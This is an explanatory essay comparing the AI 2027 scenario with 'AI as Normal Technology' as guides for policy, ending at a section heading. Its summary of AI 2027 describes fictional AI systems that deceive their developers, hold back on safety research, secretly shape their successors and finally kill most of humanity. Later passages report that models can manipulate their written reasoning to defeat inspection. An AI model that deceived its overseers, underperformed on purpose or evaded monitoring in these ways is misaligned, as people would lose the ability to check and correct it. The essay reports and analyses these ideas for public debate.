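# AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" as Rival Guides for Policymakers

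## The two accounts and how to tell whether officials took them up

Two accounts of the future of artificial intelligence appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025. AI 2027 is a dated scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass people at nearly everything within a few years. "AI as Normal Technology" is an essay that predicts AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and stay under human control. Readers soon treated the two as rivals, and the two accounts support different government measures. It is harder to tell whether any government has acted because of either one, since officials hear forecasts from many sources and seldom record which one influenced them.

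In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. The AI Futures Project, a research group in California, published it on a dedicated website on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, had left OpenAI because he thought the company was taking unacceptable risks. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger who rewrote the material to make it readable. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. The scenario has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The team wrote that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation".

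The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, published "AI as Normal Technology" by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, date the essay to 15 April 2025, though the essay's own citation line gives 14 April. The essay describes present-day AI, predicts its foreseeable future and prescribes how people should treat it. Its last part advises policymakers above all to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand, absorb and recover from harm. AI 2027 was published as a forecast, without a comparable set of recommendations, so a policy can match specific recommendations in the essay but only the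 premises of the scenario.

Neither text was a reply to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say the timing was a coincidence, because the Knight Institute had tied their essay's publication to a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms. Readers paired the two, including Ethan Zuckerman that June in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct response to the essay from the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project, later accepted the pairing with some reluctance: "Circumstances seem to have cast us as foils".

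### The terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea in its usual form as incoherent. *Strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is less extreme. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a statement that authors from both sides signed, uses the term for AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans.

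A *fast takeoff* is a passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or a few years, though usage varies. Sarma and colleagues point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used "fast" for a takeoff lasting minutes to days and "moderate" for one lasting months to years, so AI 2027 describes a moderate takeoff on his scale. The researcher Paul Christiano measured takeoff by economic output instead. In his slow takeoff, the economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, which would still be faster than any growth on record. A fast takeoff doesn't have to involve a sudden jump, and the AI Futures Project expects a smooth curve that becomes very steep.

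The steepness is supposed to come from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes "a model that builds a better model, which builds a better model". One of the main points in dispute is whether this loop would speed up without limit or soon run into a shortage of computing power, data or real-world testing.

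"AI as Normal Technology," the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, takes its vocabulary from the history of technology. A *general-purpose technology* is one that many industries build into their work, such as electricity or the internet, and *diffusion* is its spread into everyday use. The essay separates four things that people often confuse: the invention of a new method, the innovation that turns it into a product, the decision of a person or firm to adopt the product, and the wider social process by which use grows. A company can make a chatbot available to every phone owner in a day, but a hospital that wants to rely on it still has to test it, train its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. According to a comparison in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the two accounts differ over where progress comes from. In AI 2027 the decisive progress happens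 in relative isolation inside a research lab, while in the essay it comes from repeated contact between research and use.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* explains that weights are the numbers that hold what a model learned in training and determine how it responds to input. Once a developer has released them, it cannot recall them. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* describes openness as a spectrum, since a company can publish weights with little documentation or attach a licence that restricts their use.

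Loose use of these terms can badly mislead an official. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. It would be technically defensible for a briefing to give either year as the date when "AI overtakes humans", but the two dates would give a minister very different ideas of how long there is to prepare.

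### Why a forecast matters to an official

A forecast affects which problems look urgent and how much disruption is justified in fixing them. Thompson argues that the most pressing arguments over AI policy are at root disagreements about whether AI is normal. A report by Sarma and colleagues, drafted largely by language models under the direction of RAND staff, includes a table that links views of AI's future to policies. The table lists urgent investment in safety and preparation for rapid social change beside the view it illustrates with AI 2027, and a labour policy that reacts to effects as they appear beside the view of "economic skeptics", for whom the report cites Narayanan and Kapoor.

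A bill might require companies to get a licence before they train or release a powerful new model. An official who expects recursive self-improvement within three years has reason to care a great deal about how many companies can start it, because a mistake might be impossible to reverse. A licence lets the state examine a project beforehand, and to this official it would seem tolerable if useful products reached the market a year late as a result.

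An official who expects AI to take decades to spread would think the same bill intervenes at the wrong point by checking training. On this view, most harm will arise where banks, employers or criminals use AI, and regulators will have time to see it coming. Licensing also favours the few companies that can afford to comply, and if thousands of products then rely on a handful of models, a single flaw affects them all. Narayanan and Kapoor class licensing as *nonproliferation*, the attempt to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. They also object on principle that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. But they concede that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, and that the open models they favour might make one harder to control. The official therefore cannot settle the question with a compromise,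 because a weak licence might concentrate the market and still fail to stop a dangerous project.

Sarma and colleagues stress that policy decisions depend on values, legal and budgetary limits, and tolerance for risk as well as forecasts, so two people who accept the same forecast can act differently on it. A cautious minister might support licensing even while putting the chance of a fast takeoff at one in twenty. Another minister who thinks a fast takeoff is likely might oppose licensing for fear that a rival country will develop advanced AI first.

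Research in science and technology studies on how shared pictures of the future enter government is suggestive but not conclusive. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos about AI, one warning of human extinction, one calling for unhindered acceleration and one focused on present injustices. They argue that each narrows the range of policies that seem reasonable. Their evidence is the wording of the manifestos, and they claim only that such stories could enter policymaking. They also summarise two earlier studies whose evidence comes closer to government. One analysed 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found that stakeholder groups framed their concerns in different and often conflicting ways. The other examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable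 and disruptive. Governments clearly do write policy around pictures of the future, but the wording of a strategy rarely shows where a government got its picture.

### Four grades of uptake

"Influence" can mean anything from a forwarded link to a new law. Uptake, meaning how officials use an account, is easier to judge when divided into four levels, from lowest to highest. The examples below follow a fictional science ministry that comes across AI 2027.

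| Grade | Invented example | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The minister's adviser attends a talk on the scenario and brings a copy back to the office. | An attendance list, an email or the adviser's own account |
| Citation | The minister mentions AI 2027 by name in a parliamentary debate. | The transcript |
| Adoption of framing | The ministry's AI strategy makes the automation of AI research the event to watch and ranks other risks below it. | The wording and order of the strategy, set against earlier drafts |
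| Action that depends on the premises | The ministry pays for inspectors who can halt a training run once AI does most of a company's research. | A budget line or legal power, with a stated reason that collapses if a fast takeoff is impossible |

For "AI as Normal Technology", the strongest evidence of uptake might be a ministry's decision to drop a licensing bill and spend the money on hospital cybersecurity instead, explaining that AI will spread slowly and that harm arises when it is used.

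Exposure to the two accounts is common, but it is weak evidence that officials took them up. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan advised policymakers to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." The audience encountered the argument, but that doesn't show whether they acted on it. Exposure can also be second-hand. Ezra Klein, a columnist at the *New York Times*, used the two texts to represent two different views of AI, as Henry Farrell recounts in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*. An official who read Klein may know both positions without having read either text.

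Citation leaves a clearer record, but people also cite texts they reject, or cite for show. The RAND report refers to both texts, thanks both Kokotajlo and Narayanan for comments, and endorses no forecast. Adopting a text's framing is a deeper form of uptake because it affects what an institution looks for, but officials can use a framing in a speech without changing any budget. The highest grade is action on a text's premises, and a measure qualifies only if the official reason for it would fail without the premise. The case for requiring AI companies to report accidents holds with or without a fast takeoff, so the requirement cannot count as action on AI 2027's premises, even if its sponsor praises the scenario.

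The grades need not come in order. A civil servant may accept an argument and design a programme around it without ever naming the source, perhaps because citing a dramatic scenario would embarrass the minister. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a text had no effect.

### Why a matching policy is weak evidence

The opposite and more tempting error is to treat a government action as proof of influence because it resembles what AI 2027 or the essay would seem to call for. The ideas in both texts were already in circulation before April 2025. AI 2027 opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In a submission on the US government's planned AI Action Plan on 6 March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". Officials in Washington thus had a date close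 to the scenario's, from a company building the technology, four weeks before the scenario came out.

The same problem is greater for the essay, because its authors believe that many people already held some version of their view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries had been thinking along the same lines before they read the essay. The framework adapts an older theory of how innovations spread and draws partly on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain power by diffusing technologies widely. A ministry with a plan for diffusion might have got the idea from Ding, from an economist on its staff or from experience with earlier technologies.

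Some policies are too old to be evidence that officials took up either account. Export controls on AI hardware fit fears of a fast takeoff, and "AI as Normal Technology" counts them as nonproliferation, but the United States had imposed sweeping controls on AI chips well before either text existed. Other policies fit both accounts. Kapoor and colleagues jointly support transparency from AI developers, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. If a legislature passes a whistleblower law, readers can't tell from the match alone which text its members read, or whether they read either.

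A little arithmetic shows how much a match is worth. What counts is how much more probable the policy is if the text swayed the official than if it did not:

odds of influence after seeing the policy = odds before × (probability of the policy with influence ÷ probability without it)

An example with invented numbers shows why unusual details are much stronger evidence of influence than a bill's general direction. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI 2027 swayed a certain senator, who would sponsor a transparency bill with probability 70 per cent if swayed and 60 per cent if not. Sponsoring the bill raises the chance of influence only to just over 11 per cent. Now suppose the bill contains an unusual provision, a reporting duty that begins when AI does a set share of a company's research, which the senator would include with probability 20 per cent if swayed and 1 per cent if not.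 That provision alone would raise the chance from 10 to about 69 per cent, though the senator may have got the idea through someone else's paper.

Timing is only limited evidence of influence. If a premise is missing from a March 2025 draft but present in a June one, influence becomes more plausible, but some other event may have both drawn readers to the paper and changed officials' minds. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, in August 2025. They found this strange, since their argument does not depend on whether capabilities stall. A politician who was reading the essay that autumn and lost interest in strict AI rules may have done both because of GPT-5. Separating these explanations would require drafts, correspondence or testimony from the staff who did the work. Testimony has its own bias, since authors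 like to believe they were heard and officials like to take credit for the ideas.

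## AI 2027: a forecast of fast takeoff

AI 2027 depends above all on the premise that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a decade of ordinary progress will take about a year. The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. Kokotajlo and colleagues made up the names to avoid singling out real firms.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

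The story begins in mid-2025, when AI agents can order a meal or write useful code but often bungle the job, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. OpenBrain concentrates on models that can help with AI research, hoping to stay ahead of both China and its American competitors. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. AI begins to take jobs later that year, and 10,000 people protest against it in Washington.

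In January 2027 OpenBrain is training Agent-2, a model that learns from new data every day, and decides not to release it. By March the company has Agent-3, a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research becomes only four times faster, because Agent-3 is still weak at deciding which experiments to run and extra coding brings diminishing returns.

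By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. They suggest ideas that the AIs have often tested weeks earlier. Agent-4 arrives in September, and a single copy is better at AI research than any person. In the race version of the story, OpenBrain has a superintelligence by December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier on research speed |
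|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps human programmers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 works in teams that human researchers manage | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AIs dominate AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher | 50 |

A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. At the March 2027 multiplier of 4, OpenBrain does four months of ordinary research in one month. At the September multiplier of 50, it does 50 months of research, or just over four years, in the same time. If each multiplier in the table holds until the next one begins, OpenBrain does 113 months of ordinary research in the first nine months of 2027, or nearly nine and a half years, including the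 50 months in September.

AI improves more slowly than these figures suggest, because the multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of recent progress to better algorithms and half to greater computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate in the story, so the tenfold multiplier in June makes overall progress only about five times faster. Faster research would also run into diminishing returns and physical limits sooner. AIs with a multiplier of 100 would reach in 18 to 37 days the limits that human scientists would reach in five to ten years. The forecast therefore assumes that researchers have many large improvements left to find.

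AI 2027 dates the later milestones by estimating how long people would need to get from each one to the next, then shortening the estimate to account for AI's help. For example, a step that would take human researchers four years takes about two months if AI makes research 25 times faster.

### The race with China and the warning signs

In AI 2027, China's leaders commit themselves fully to AI in mid-2026 and begin merging the country's AI research into one project under DeepCent. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, because American export controls keep the best chips out of reach. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, copying 4 per cent of the weights from each of 25 servers in under two hours. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25.

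Meanwhile, OpenBrain is losing control of its models. Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning that the goals it picked up in training differ from the ones the company wrote down for it. Training rewarded impressive results, and researchers could tell honesty from the appearance of honesty only in the few subjects where they could check the answers. Agent-4 does much of the work on its successor and secretly tries to make that successor serve Agent-4's goals.

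The safety team finds signs of this but no proof. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, which suggests that it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover when it has no reason to consider either. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

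### Two endings

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of the committee and then of most senior officials. China offers large concessions for a pause, but the president turns them down because America is winning. In 2028 both countries let AI run special economic zones, which are making a million robots a month by the end of the year. A peace deal in 2029 replaces both sides' AIs with a joint successor, but the old AIs designed it to serve themselves. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

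In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, brings in several dozen outside experts and questions isolated copies until their stories conflict. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in plain English that people can read. Safer-1 multiplies research speed by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to move most of the trailing companies' computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

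American superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and this time it obeys people. China's AI does not, and it secretly betrays its own government in a deal with the American AI. Humanity survives and grows rich, but a small committee controls the AIs, and the scenario leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

Lifland said on Daniel Filan's podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wrote a second ending partly to work out what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look too sure of disaster. They also tried to write a version in which a delay of two or three months was not enough to make AI safe. They couldn't find a realistic way for the United States and China to allow more time, so even the happy ending needs a lot of luck.

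### How the team wrote it

The project began in early 2024 with a draft mostly by Lifland. The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and when they reached the end they discarded the draft and started again. They used the tabletop exercises and expert comments in these rewrites. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They consider those years much better grounded than 2027, when AI begins to speed up its own development, and they thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower.

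Kokotajlo also had a forecasting record. In August 2021 he wrote a rougher scenario that anticipated $100 million training runs, broad controls on chip exports and models that reason step by step. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the scenario also got many things wrong.

Five supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. According to Filan's interview with Lifland, the team made most of the computing forecast early and used its numbers in the plot. For Agent-4's goals, they listed several possibilities and chose the one they thought most likely, though Lifland recalled giving it a probability of only 10 or 20 per cent. He said the supplements on timelines and takeoff came late, when moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so they mainly explained dates the team had already chosen.

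So much detail makes the exact story very unlikely, as the team knew. Lifland argued in its defence that a writer who picks the most likely event every month ends up with a future that is too calm. If some kind of shock has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month, the best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one such shock in two years is 52 per cent.

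### Why the title misled people about the date

The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, or close to it, for AI to take over from human workers, but thought it would probably happen later. A forecaster can hold both views, for example by giving 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and giving all earlier years a combined 10 per cent and all later years 70 per cent. The forecaster's median, the date by which the event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened, would then fall after 2027.

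When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team expected. The team kept 2027 partly because it would have been annoying to change.

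Many readers missed the distinction. The AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared its old most likely year with the date a newer model gave when every input was set to its median. Because these are different kinds of figure, the gap between them was a poor measure of how much the team had changed its mind. The team did lengthen its forecasts after publication, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace of events at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. But the team also admitted that it had not reported its original medians very prominently. An official who knew only the title could easily have mistaken a possible date for a confident prediction.

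### What the plot implies for governments

Kokotajlo told the columnist Ross Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that the events of the scenario would be "quite bad for humanity" and that the team was not advising anyone to bring them about. Even so, a reader could take a programme for government from the story, because a few official decisions appear to determine how it ends:

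- **Security.** The White House tightens the security terms of OpenBrain's contract just before China steals Agent-2, which is too late.
- **Export controls.** A shortage of chips is the main reason why DeepCent works more slowly than OpenBrain.
- **Oversight of models in internal use.** Britain's AI Safety Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only outside release as deployment, so London knows nothing about Agent-3.
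- **Emergency powers.** In the slowdown ending, the Defense Production Act gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's computing power.
- **A treaty with China.** The president refuses a pause in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, both countries switch to chips that can run only AIs bound by their treaty.

The executive branch makes nearly all of these decisions. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the scenario in his newsletter but found it worrying that governments had almost no part in inventing the technology.

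AI 2027 can't show that any of these measures would work, since its writers decided what would follow from each one. The 6–4 vote saves humanity in the story because they assumed that a short delay would be enough to make AI safe. Readers can also draw conclusions that the team would oppose. Kokotajlo and colleagues posted a version of the scenario on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter argued that if China's leaders believed it, they should probably blockade Taiwan at once to even out access to chips.

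The team's advice in 2025 was brief and much milder than the plot. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues call slowing down a better choice than racing, but they leave their recommendations, which they promise will be "quite different from what is depicted here", to later work. In the meantime, they refer readers to an op-ed in *Time* on AI transparency measures. The joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor later added support for independent audits and whistleblower protection. These measures would all help with a problem in the story, where the public learns about Agent-4 only through a leak, but none of them requires a government to take over companies or halt research. The team published a full plan, AI 2040: Plan A, only in 2026.

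### Readers outside government

AI 2027 reached far more people than think-tank reports usually do. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, and video adaptations drew millions of views. Her colleagues made one of them, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, which retells the plot in about half an hour. The AI 2027 team also discussed the scenario on a three-hour podcast when it came out.

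The press and prominent researchers helped spread AI 2027. Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in May 2025 and said reading the scenario had given him about two hours of "pretty dark thoughts". Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, recommended it while noting that "nobody has a crystal ball". US Vice President JD Vance also read it.

Lifland thought the format helped because a story feels more urgent than an abstract argument and people are more likely to finish it. That appeal also makes the audience figures hard to interpret, since someone can watch a gripping video to the end without accepting its premises. Nor do visit counts show how many visitors worked in government.

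### The dispute over the timelines model

The harshest criticism concerned the model that the team published to support its date for the superhuman coder. The model starts from work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The team thought the doublings might keep speeding up, in which case AI could succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person years by March 2027.

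Peter Johnson, another commenter on the post by Kokotajlo and colleagues, found that this assumption made the model almost indifferent to what AI could do at the start. In the runs with accelerating growth, the length of tasks became infinite within ten of the initial doubling periods. That happens when each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, then

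time for *n* doublings = 10*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which can never exceed 10*T*. With a first doubling of four months, AI could handle tasks of any length within 40 months.

Johnson compared a starting task length of four hours with an absurd one of 15 milliseconds. A goal of about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, is 10 doublings above the first and about 30 above the second. If the doubling time stays at four months, the two starting points reach the goal after 40 and 120 months. If growth accelerates, they reach it after 26 and 38 months, so making the first AI almost a million times weaker delays the result by only a year. By Johnson's estimate, runs with accelerating growth made up 40 to 45 per cent of the total and almost entirely determined the model's median.

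Lifland first replied that the medians in Johnson's own graph ranged from 2027 to 2035, too wide a spread to call indifference. He later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting point was very low, and promised changes. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, went further that June. It argued that the case for accelerating growth was conceptually flawed and that even the supposedly exponential version of the model was not exponential. Lifland had released a corrected model on 8 June, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied, and worried that people were making life decisions based on the model.

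The team answered that the corrected model still gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, although its medians had moved to 2029 and 2030. They considered it the least bad model available and challenged critics to build a better one. Other commentators took positions between the two sides. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted much of the critique but defended the use of imperfect models. Its author had already set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* found that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data.

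The critics have the stronger technical argument, since a forecast of when AI will reach a certain level ought to depend heavily on its present level. But refuting the model doesn't refute the story, because the story's date came before the model. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022, and early work on the model persuaded him to push it to 2028. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the supplements turned a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution", which was too generous as far as the dates were concerned. The year in the title was mainly one experienced forecaster's judgement, and officials had little reason to treat the model as independent confirmation of it.

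## AI as Normal Technology: slow diffusion and resilience

AI 2027 follows one company, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the hospitals, law firms and government offices that have to work out what to do with AI. The four parts of their essay cover the speed of progress, work and control in a world with advanced AI, the risks, and policy.

The statement "AI is normal technology" in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is a description, a prediction, and a prescription. The description is that today's AI is a tool and that comparing it to a human mind explains little about its effects. The prediction is that those effects will arrive gradually and people will stay in charge. The prescription is that governments should treat AI as they have treated other powerful technologies, without drastic intervention or waiting for scientific breakthroughs. A reader can accept the description but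 doubt the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor present the prediction as their median outcome, but they give no probabilities and decline to guess what comes afterwards. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when someone could usefully have planned for an industrial world but not for computers.

### What "normal" does not mean

Because the title had caused confusion, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, explains that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable. Nobody could have worked out the social effects of cars or social media from the engineering alone. Most observers had not foreseen AI companions or "AI psychosis", while the AI manipulation of elections that many people predicted had not materialised. The guide adds that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have signalled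 the paper's disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

The guide also restates the thesis that a long causal chain runs from better AI to effects on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a lab develops it. People therefore have many chances to intervene, even if AI starts to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to anyone who shares their outlook.

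AI 2027 describes Agent-4 doing its damage while OpenBrain is using it internally for research. If this internal use counts as development, then development can be dangerous. If it counts as deployment, then deployment can happen in an afternoon, without the slow steps a hospital has to go through to adopt AI.

The guide separates the economic and safety arguments and says that a reader might believe only one of them. Thompson, for example, ranks the essay among the best and wisest things he has read about AI and thinks growth and employment figures fit it, but he is much less reassured about the dangers.

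### From invention to everyday use

In his World Bank slides, Narayanan split AI's path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own measure of progress and speed limits.

| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
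| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that had already been made. In practice, a warning is useful only before the doctor acts, when that information doesn't yet exist.

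Even if a product works, doctors still have to choose to use it. In an American Medical Association survey cited by the guide, most doctors reported using AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to about 12 per cent in 2024. Adoption also depends on malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices, which no hospital can change by itself.

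Experts in AI can misjudge this process. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training as radiologists, predicting that AI would surpass them within five years. Narayanan's slides, however, show projections of the profession growing for decades, and he adds that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are known to beat AI at anything.

The stages also feed back into each other, because developers learn from use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but it took more than two decades because it wasn't safe to test unproven cars on public roads in large numbers. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so the same slow learning may have to happen separately in each industry or even each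 firm.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The same study estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or about a quarter more output in each hour of use. Even if a far better model had doubled output in those hours, the gain would have been at most 3.5 per cent until people used it more. Electricity likewise hardly raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines.

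These cases support the claim that adoption in risky or tightly organised settings has been slow. They are weaker evidence about the future, because the barriers to adoption may weaken. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a blog post comparing the two accounts, argues that profit and rivalry between the United States and China will speed up adoption, and points to the special economic zones in AI 2027, where governments remove the usual obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that the race had so far been about building models, and that they saw no matching rush to adopt them carelessly. But they left military AI out of their analysis, where a government under pressure might be most willing to cut corners.

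Slow adoption is even less reassuring about criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in May 2026 that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

### Why people might stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that capability must turn into power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They divide the path to losing human control into two steps: greater capability gives AI more power, and more power leads to the loss of control. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that the first step will happen and try to give powerful AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining that power.

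Narayanan and Kapoor borrow most of their methods for controlling AI from older fields of engineering. An AI agent that orders a hospital's drugs, for example, could have access to the supplier's catalogue but not to patient records. A spending limit could halt the agent automatically, staff could cancel any order within a day, and a simpler program could pass unusual orders to a pharmacist. These controls don't require a person to approve every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requirement would either lead people to approve decisions without checking them or make the system lose out to a cheaper, less safe one. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it.

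"AI as Normal Technology" also expects market forces to help, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. The paper gives social media as a counterexample, where harms are hard to trace to a particular product and neither customers nor regulators forced companies to put safety first.

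Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, for the same reason, that a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI that pretends to behave well until it has enough power is a harder case. They call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it.

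That confidence depends on the inspection tools continuing to work, and one of the main ones is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that developers can rely less and less on a model's written reasoning to check its intentions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Advanced models can manipulate that reasoning, and some complete complex tasks without producing any. This weakens the assumption that a system has to prove itself trustworthy before anyone gives it more responsibility, because a deceptive system could pass the tests. It doesn't affect the spending limit or the cancelled order in the hospital.

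The blogger theahura (2026) raises another objection in *AI is not a normal technology*, seeing no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including supervise other AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that handing over whole tasks makes systems harder to understand and control, and that companies will hold back because of the risk. But companies may not hold back for long if they see competitors save money by removing human supervisors.

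### Why they call superintelligence incoherent

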